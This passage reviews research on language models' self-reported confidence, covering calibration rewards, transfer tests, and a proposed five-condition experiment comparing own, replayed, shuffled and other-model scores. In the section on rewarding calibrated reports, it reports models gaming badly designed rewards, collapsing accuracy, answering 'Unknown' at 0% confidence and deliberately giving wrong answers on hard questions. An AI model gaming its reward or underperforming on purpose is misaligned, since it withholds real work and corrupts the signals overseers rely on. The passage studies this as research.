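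Gemma now wrote either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it scored 5% and on 77.1% of those it scored 95%, so both scores were too extreme. This probably reflects the labels, because Gemma had got all ten answers right or all ten wrong on about 85% of the training questions.

The shuffled version shows that Gemma's improvement depended on matching labels to questions, not just on practice in writing scores. It does not show that Gemma used its own certainty, because shuffling breaks the link between labels and the wording of the questions as well as the link between labels and certainty. If Gemma had learned that questions about obscure people usually have low labels, shuffling would have removed that improvement too. The study mentions that Gemma may have learned surface features of the questions.

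Before Gemma was trained on the assigned labels, a classifier could use its activations to separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.837. Training may therefore have taught Gemma to report information already present in its activations. The training also changed Gemma's answers and lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the improved scores apply to a somewhat different and less accurate set of answers. The result comes from one small model and a single training run, so it needs replication.

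### Rewarding calibrated reports

With reinforcement learning, researchers do not have to choose a target score. The model writes an answer and a score, and receives a reward that depends on both the score and whether the answer is right. One option is to penalise the model by its Brier score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *q*, the expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

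= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's reported confidence *q* affects only the (*q* − *p*)² term of the expected penalty, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*, the chance that the answer is right. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For example, if an answer has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 80% gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while reporting 95% gives 0.1825.

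A model trained only on this penalty can avoid it by giving an obviously wrong answer and reporting 0%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding a reward of 1 for a right answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability.

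They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For some questions they removed the relevant paragraphs, so that the model would have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other question sets, including sets on trivia, mathematics and science.

| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
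|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, scored by a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward greatly improved the scores and had little effect on accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.0% for the model rewarded only for right answers. The separate classifier was another copy of Qwen, trained to judge written solutions. The model's own scores ranked answers better than the classifier did on the unfamiliar sets, which might suggest privileged access. However, the classifier was judging a different model's answers. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the classifier ranked answers to similar problems better than the model's own scores did (AUROC 0.78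 against 0.67).

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models exploit badly designed rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5 3B on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

They also tried doubling the penalty while keeping the reward for a right answer at 1. The best expected reward is then *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative if *p* is below 50%, so on hard questions the model gets a higher expected reward by being wrong on purpose. Compared with rewarding only right answers, this lowered accuracy from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest questions in their version of HotpotQA. The drop was smaller on the easiest questions, from 62.7% to 53.0%. The model was apparently more likely to give up on questions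 it would probably have got wrong.

Some reward formulas have the same ideal confidence report but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with them tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. The researchers' choice of formula can therefore still push scores up or down, even though nobody assigns a number to any question. More recent work still modifies the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, also uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning.

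A calibration reward also favors distinguishing between questions of the same type. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions in a sub-task and a 30% chance on the other half. The method used by Lin and colleagues would label every answer 60%. The average Brier penalty is 0.24 if the model always reports 60%, and 0.15 if it reports 90% or 30% to match each question. But the reward is the same whether the model distinguishes the questions by its own certainty, their wording or both.

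### What transfer can show

If a model has only memorised which number goes with each type of training question, its scores should not improve on subjects outside its training questions. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 mini on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, then asking it about medicine, law and common misconceptions. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on the medical questions and from 0.67 to 0.73 on the misconceptions. On the legal questions, ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.20. Calibration worsened on the misconceptions, where ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

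These results count against simple memorisation, but they do not show that the model was reporting an internal signal. Some signs of difficulty, such as rare names or a need for several reasoning steps, appear in many subjects. A model that had learned to recognise them could also give better scores on medical questions.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether confidence training carries over when a model expresses its confidence in a different way. They showed models two questions and asked which one the models were more likely to answer correctly. Training a model to write confidence scores did not reliably make it better at this choice, and training it on the choice did not improve its written scores. If training had given the model a better general sense of its own certainty, both should have improved. They conclude that the model learned two separate routines.

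Their result does not rule out a shared internal signal. Training on written scores may have taught the model to convert an existing signal into a number, which would not help it choose between two questions. Training GPT-4.1 mini on both tasks together further improved its written scores on the unfamiliar subjects, raising overall AUROC from 0.73 to 0.76. Its choices between questions also improved, but Llama 3.1 70B's did not.

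Another test is to compare the scores a model gives to different answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the scores should add up to no more than 100%. A model that rates only the question could exceed this limit, for example by giving both "Minsk" and "Vilnius" 80%.

Damani and colleagues checked this by sampling several answers to each question and adding up the scores for the distinct ones. With the calibration reward, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets the totals were often above 100%, though closer to it than those of the model rewarded only for right answers. The model may therefore have learned to compare answers on the kind of question it trained on, but relied more on the question when scoring answers to other kinds. General overconfidence would also raise the totals, so they don't establish how much the learned score depends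 on the answer.

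## How should an experiment compare the two kinds of score?

No published study appears to compare a model's self-reported scores with imposed scores on the same answers. Researchers have either collected self-reported scores and compared them with other estimates, or imposed scores and measured what the model did next. The five-condition design proposed below combines methods from both.

### The closest published experiment

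*Firm or Fickle?* (2025) introduced a method that adds confidence scores to a conversation. GPT-4o answered factual questions and then received eight follow-up messages, many of which challenged or misled it. The researchers calculated a token score for each reply and added it to the conversation history. Average accuracy over the eight follow-ups was 74.8% with the scores and 71.3% without them. Adding scores may therefore help, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model used the information in them or would have done as well with any number.

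Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) came closer to answering that question in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* by adding a version with random scores. They used GPT-5.1 and eight messages such as "Are you sure?" and "Most people disagree with this."

| Scores in the conversation | Accuracy over eight challenges |
|---|---|
| None | 98.50% |
| Token score for the whole reply | 98.39% |
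| Token score for the answer only | 98.29% |
| Random number from 50% to 100% | 98.88% |

The table gives little support for Li and colleagues' conclusions that random scores work better than token scores and that having any scores in the conversation seems to help. Both kinds of token score did slightly worse than no score, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. In the main test, GPT-5.1 started with 578 correct answers. With that many answers and eight challenges to each, the gap between the best and worst rows is about 27 replies out of 4,624. The main test also had no inserted scores, and GPT-5.1's accuracy there was 98.92%, higher than any figure in the table. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain all the differences.

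Li and colleagues' experiment would not have settled the question even with more data. It used token scores, not self-reports, and the token scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.57), so replacing them with random numbers removed little information. The replacement also lowered the average score from 93.5% to about 75%. Because the experiment challenged only correct answers, it could not test whether a low score helps a model withdraw a wrong one.

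### Why beating random numbers proves little

Suppose an experimenter compares a model's confidence scores with random numbers between 0% and 100%. The random numbers have an expected Brier score of 0.333, whatever the model's accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and writes 75% after every answer gets 0.2625. It beats the random numbers, although its confidence scores contain no information about any particular answer.

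A fairer comparison keeps the model's own scores and changes only which answers they are assigned to. In the earlier example of ten answers, the model gave five answers a score of 0.9, and four of them were right. It gave the other five a score of 0.6, and two of them were right. Suppose that after the experimenter shuffles the scores, three of the five answers at each level are right.

| Measure | Model's own scores | Shuffled scores |
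|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.285 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Shuffling does not change ECE. The 0.9 scores are now 0.3 too high and the 0.6 scores are exactly right, so the average error is still 0.15. This can easily happen with an overconfident model, because when scores are too high at every level, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy (here, 0.75 − 0.60), and shuffling changes neither average. ECE alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the model's own scores from shuffled ones.

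The Brier score does change, and the size of the change has a simple meaning. If *c* is the confidence score and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

Brier score = mean(*c*²) + mean(*y*²) − 2 × mean(*cy*)

Shuffling affects only the last term. On average, it raises the Brier score by twice the covariance between confidence and correctness. In the example, the covariance is 0.48 − 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.03, so the Brier score rises by 0.06.

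Even the shuffled scores beat the random numbers (0.285 against 0.333), because their values are closer to the model's overall accuracy. Scores that beat random numbers may therefore reflect only a rough estimate of how often the model is right.

### Five versions of the same conversation

The model first answers each question and then rates its answer in a separate step. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) used this order so that the model could not change its answer while rating its confidence. The experimenter then keeps the exact wording of the answer, because if the answer changed along with the score, the experimenter could not tell which had caused an effect. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), replacing a small Qwen model's wrong answers with correct ones lowered its stated confidence, but replacing them with other plausible wrong answers lowered it by a similar amount.

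Next, the experimenter creates five versions of each conversation. For example, if the model answered "Minsk" and reported 80% confidence, the versions might be:

| Condition | Score after "Minsk" | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 80% | The model writes it, and the conversation continues |
| Replayed score | 80% | The experimenter enters the same conversation in a new session |
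| Shuffled score | 55% | The model gave it to its answer to another question |
| Another model's score | 95% | A different model rated "Minsk" as an answer to this question |
| No score | None | A neutral sentence takes its place |

The model's own score and the replayed score should have the same effects, because identical text gives identical activations. Comparing them mainly checks the set-up. A difference beyond chance could mean that the experimenter changed the spacing or left out some of the model's reasoning.

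Comparing replayed with shuffled scores tests whether it matters that a score belongs to the answer it appears with. The experimenter inserts both kinds, and they have the same mean and spread. If replayed scores predict the model's certainty better, they contain information about individual questions. If they also lead to better decisions, the model can use that information when it reads the score.

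Comparing the condition without a score to the one with shuffled scores shows how an uninformative number affects the model's behaviour. Comparing it to the one with replayed scores shows whether the number gives the model anything it could not recover from the question and answer. If a model decided equally well with a replayed score and with no score, but worse with a shuffled one, that would suggest that it can reassess the answer when it needs to, but that a misleading number can interfere.

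A model's own scores could beat shuffled scores because they reflect how hard each question looks, rather than how certain the model is of its answer. An experimenter can partly control for this by having another model estimate each question's difficulty from its wording alone, then shuffling scores only among questions of similar estimated difficulty. If the model's own scores still do better, their advantage is less likely to come from apparent difficulty alone.

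### Testing for privileged access

Another model's score shows how well an outsider can judge the answer from the same visible text. A simple comparison is not enough, though, because the other model may just know more or less about the subject. Binder and colleagues dealt with this by having two models predict both their own behaviour and each other's. An experimenter can do the same with confidence by having models A and B each rate both sets of answers:

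self-advantage = ½ × [(A rating A − B rating A) + (B rating B − A rating B)]

Each term measures how good the scores are, using a metric such as AUROC. Suppose A's ratings have an AUROC of 0.75 for its own answers and 0.78 for B's answers, while B's ratings have an AUROC of 0.70 for A's answers and 0.77 for its own. The self-advantage is ½ × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.02. A is the better judge of both sets of answers, but the subtraction cancels this out and leaves a small advantage for self-rating.

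The answer must also be in the same position for both models. If A rated an answer in the assistant's turn and B rated it in the user's turn, the ownership bias could look like privileged access. It also helps to choose models from different families, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did, because closely related models may share knowledge and habits.

Experimenters should not expect a large self-advantage. Xiao and colleagues found that five models, without fine-tuning, were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than each other's. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about how one of them behaves when a prompt changes. The other model predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did. Neither study tested whether confidence scores predict a model's own certainty, where privileged access should be most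 useful.

### What to measure

Comparing the scores with **correctness** shows how useful they are for finding mistakes. Since the answer is fixed, the experimenter can check all the scores against the answer key without running the model again. The grading rule also has to stay fixed. When Kim and Kang switched to accepting only exact matches, the ECE gap between written and token scores changed by an average of 0.181 for token scores read after a bare question.

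**Resampling agreement** is closer to the model's certainty. The experimenter asks the original question repeatedly in new sessions and counts how often the model gives the fixed answer. With ten samples, the standard error is about 14 percentage points if the true rate is 70%, so the measure is rough for a single answer but usable over hundreds of answers. The count must include wrong answers as well as correct ones. The ten-sample measure in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* counted only correct answers, so its AUROC of 0.999 depended on the answer key.

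**Keeping or withdrawing the answer** shows whether the model acts on a score. Kumaran's two-stage abstention task is a good starting point, with the score left in the conversation when the model decides. The experimenter should test the wording first, because the score can have little effect if the model almost never withdraws an answer. In Kumaran's tests, models without reasoning withdrew between 6% and 83% of their answers.

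A fresh rating shows whether the planted score changed the model's assessment of the answer. If the score is still in the conversation, the model may copy it. But if the experimenter deletes the score and everything after it, the remaining text is the same in every condition, so the ratings can differ only by chance. One solution is to let the model write a short review of its answer after it sees the score. The experimenter then deletes the score and any mention of it in the review, and asks for a new rating. A lower rating after a planted 30% would show that the number affected what the model wrote about the answer.

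**Disowning the score** means that the model says someone else wrote it. The experimenter asks the model directly whether it wrote the score, as Wang and colleagues did with planted text. The experimenter also asks about scores the model did write, to measure how often it wrongly disowns them.

The last three measurements need separate copies of the conversation, because a model that has just withdrawn its answer may also rate it lower. Measuring both decisions and ratings is useful because they can diverge. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), models often changed their answers when other answers contradicted them, but no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079.

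### What different explanations predict

A model's self-reported score might come from an internal state or from imitating how people talk about confidence. The model might also follow any number in its context, regardless of where the number came from. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Measurement | The report reads an internal state | The report imitates human talk | The model follows the number in context |
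|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting resampling agreement, own against shuffled scores, for questions that look equally hard | Own scores do better | Little difference | No prediction |
| Predicting resampling agreement, self-advantage over another model | Positive | About zero | No prediction |
| Withdrawing an answer after a shuffled score | Depends mainly on the original score | Depends on the planted score, as it might for a person who had said it | Depends on the planted score |
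| Fresh rating after a review, with the score deleted | Close to the original | Moves with the planted score if the review adopted its tone | Close to the original |
| Rating with an unrelated number nearby, such as "Item 30" | No change | No change | Moves towards the number |
| Disowning a planted score | More likely the further it is from the original | More likely for numbers people rarely use, such as 37% | Unlikely |

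The explanations are compatible, because a model could base its own report on an internal state and still follow a planted number afterwards. The first two rows test where the report comes from, while the others mostly test what the model does with a score it reads. Results in the first two rows should therefore count for more in deciding whether the self-report is a genuine assessment.

The unrelated number is an extra control for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards an arbitrary number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models with low confidence are susceptible to anchors even when they are accurate, while confidently wrong models can resist them. If planted scores work the same way, they should most affect answers with low resampling agreement, so the experimenter should report results separately for answers with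 high and low agreement.

### Scores planted before the answer

Testing the effect of a phrase such as "I'm 90% sure it's" before the model answers requires a separate experiment, because the five conditions use a fixed answer. The experimenter randomly assigns a score to each question, inserts the phrase with that score, lets the model answer, and measures accuracy and resampling agreement at each score. A neutral phrase of similar length provides a baseline without a score.

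The experimenter should also compare the results with answers to which the model itself gave the same score. This requires sampling each question many times and comparing answers to the same question, because the model may give 90% mostly to easy questions. A difference in accuracy would show that the answers given with a planted score differ from those the model scores the same way itself, but it would not show which score better describes the model's certainty.

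### Assigning and wording the scores

Each answer should go through all five conditions. The model keeps no memory between separate sessions, so one condition cannot affect another as it might with a human participant. The experimenter should still mix the order of the conditions, since a company may update its model during the experiment.

A single shuffle can leave scores correlated with correctness by chance, especially in a small sample. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* checked before training that the correlation between its real and shuffled labels was between −0.05 and 0.05. An experimenter can make the same check with inserted scores, or repeat the shuffle many times and average the results.

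Repeated scores are a bigger problem. If a model gives a score of 100 on 68% of questions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's study, a random shuffle would assign 100 again to about 46% of answers (0.68²), and the replayed and shuffled conversations would be identical for those answers. Experimenters should check for repeated scores in a pilot. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats scores of 95% or more as saturated, and its plan included testing whether choosing from a set of phrases works better than giving numbers for models that fail its validity check.

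Another model's scores also need adjusting before the experimenter inserts them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, average confidence ranged from 62.4% to 88.3%, and a score was a much better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right. Unadjusted scores could therefore change a model's behaviour just by being higher or lower overall. To prevent this, the experimenter can give the first model's highest score to the answer the other model rated highest, its second-highest score to the answer rated second highest, and so on.

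The text around the score must be the same in every condition, and the score must appear in the same turn. Kim and Kang's context shift shows how much wording can change a token score. The condition without a score also needs a sentence in the same place, because even irrelevant text can affect confidence. Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning models gave the maximum confidence score to significantly more problems when the prompt contained additional context than when it contained only the problem.

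Follow-up questions should be neutral as well. In *Not One Belief* (2026), asking a question again changed almost no wrong answers to right ones, while saying "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable even though it suggested no alternative. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade Llama 3.1 8B to change its answers to trivia questions, and the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.42. A follow-up that challenged the answer would mix the effect of the challenge with that of the planted score.

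All these conditions present the score as the model's own. An experimenter can test the effect of that attribution by keeping the number and changing only its stated source. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) used prompts that attributed an initial answer to another language model and stated how accurate a further model's advice was. Prompts could attribute a confidence score to another model in the same way.

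### Pre-registration and paired comparisons

Five measurements and four main comparisons (own with replayed, replayed with shuffled, replayed with another model's, and shuffled with none) allow up to 20 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, on average one of the 20 will look significant even if nothing had an effect. The experimenter should therefore choose one or two primary tests before collecting data, and publish the choice along with the prompts, the rules for excluding answers and the smallest difference that would matter. A sensible first choice is to test whether replayed scores predict resampling agreement better than shuffled ones among questions that look equally hard.

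Pre-registration lets readers see which results came from later changes to the plan, as in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, but it does not prevent design mistakes.

Because the same answers appear in every condition, the analysis should compare each answer with itself. One method is the paired bootstrap:

1. Draw questions at random from the experiment, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original.
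2. Keep the results from all conditions for each question drawn.
3. Calculate the difference between two conditions.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Meyer and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* used 10,000. For yes-or-no outcomes such as withdrawing an answer, McNemar's test also checks whether chance could explain the difference, counting only the questions on which the two conditions gave different results.

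### How many questions?

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether replayed scores lead to better decisions than shuffled ones. A decision is good if the model keeps a right answer or withdraws a wrong one. A pilot suggests that 12% of questions get a good decision only with the replayed score, 8% only with the shuffled score, and the other 80% get the same result with both. The expected difference is 4 percentage points.

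For each question, the difference between the two conditions is 1, 0 or −1. Its variance is about 0.20, the share of questions on which the conditions differ, so the standard error for *n* questions is √(0.20 / *n*). To have an 80% chance of a 95% interval that excludes zero, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

*n* = 2.8² × 0.20 / 0.04² = 980

The experiment would need about 980 questions. If shuffling left half of the scores unchanged, both the 12% and the 8% would be about half as large, and the number needed would double to 1,960.

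With 980 questions, the three measurements that continue the conversation would take 13,720 runs, or 14 per question. This total leaves out the disowning measurement in the condition without a score, where the model has no score to disown. Each review also needs a second call for the fresh rating, and measuring resampling agreement with ten samples per question would add 9,800 calls. Running all of this is affordable for short factual questions but expensive for long reasoning tasks.

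Tests of privileged access may need more questions. Ashuach and colleagues found a self-advantage only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, which made up about 20% of their factual questions. To get 980 such questions, an experimenter would need to start with about 4,900.

The number of mistakes also matters. DeepSeek made only nine errors, so Meyer and colleagues could not tell whether averaging its stated confidence with its agreement across resampled answers helped. AUROC rose by 0.017, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.029 to 0.086. Adding questions that a model nearly always gets right would do little to narrow that interval.

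### Missing replies and hidden reasoning

The comparison can be biased if replies are harder to read in one condition than in another. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a program could read 470 of 498 multiple-choice replies from the model trained on real labels, but only 66 from the model trained on shuffled labels. The readable replies may not have been typical, so a fully controlled comparison was not possible, according to the paper.

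The experimenter should remove answers without a readable self-reported score before creating the five versions, so that all conditions start with the same answers. Any later unreadable replies should stay in the results as a separate category. In the sample-size example, unreadable replies to 4% of questions in one condition could produce the whole expected difference if the experimenter counted them as bad decisions. For most models in *Geometric Parrots*, more than 97% of answers had a valid confidence score both before and after a challenge, but in one condition Gemini 3.8 Flash had both scores for only 918 of 1,658 answers.

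Reasoning models create another difficulty. If a model reasons privately before giving a score, the experimenter may be unable to replay that reasoning, so the own and replayed conditions would no longer contain the same text. If the reasoning is visible, it may include a statement such as "I'm about 80% sure", which would contradict a planted score of 55%. The simplest solution is to turn reasoning off, as *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) did for the small models it tested. With an open-weight reasoning model, the experimenter can instead keep the reasoning and remove explicit confidence statements in all five conditions. Doubts expressed less explicitly would remain, so the results might not apply to reasoning the model had not written down.

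*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* notes that the GPT and Claude services require a temperature of 1 when extended thinking is on, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The experimenter then needs to run each conversation several times to distinguish the effect of a score from random variation.

### Working without activations or prefill

Most of the design works with closed models, because the experimenter can put the answer and score in an earlier assistant turn. If a service does not allow this, all the text can go in one user message. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* did this for its confidence ratings by showing each model a question and telling it that it had "previously provided" the answer. An experimenter could add the earlier score to such a message. The own and replayed conditions would then be the same, and the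 experiment would measure how models treat a score reported to them, which may differ from how they treat one in their own turn.

Without prefill, the model can still be asked to give its own score after the answer. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* asked for replies in numbered fields, with confidence third, after the model's judgment and reasons. When a company does not provide token probabilities, agreement among resampled answers can replace token scores.

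To test whether a particular internal state caused the score, researchers need an open-weight model and an intervention such as the activation swaps that Kumaran and colleagues used. They could add these swaps to the five-condition experiment and check whether the swaps change the self-reported score, the decision to withdraw the answer, or both.
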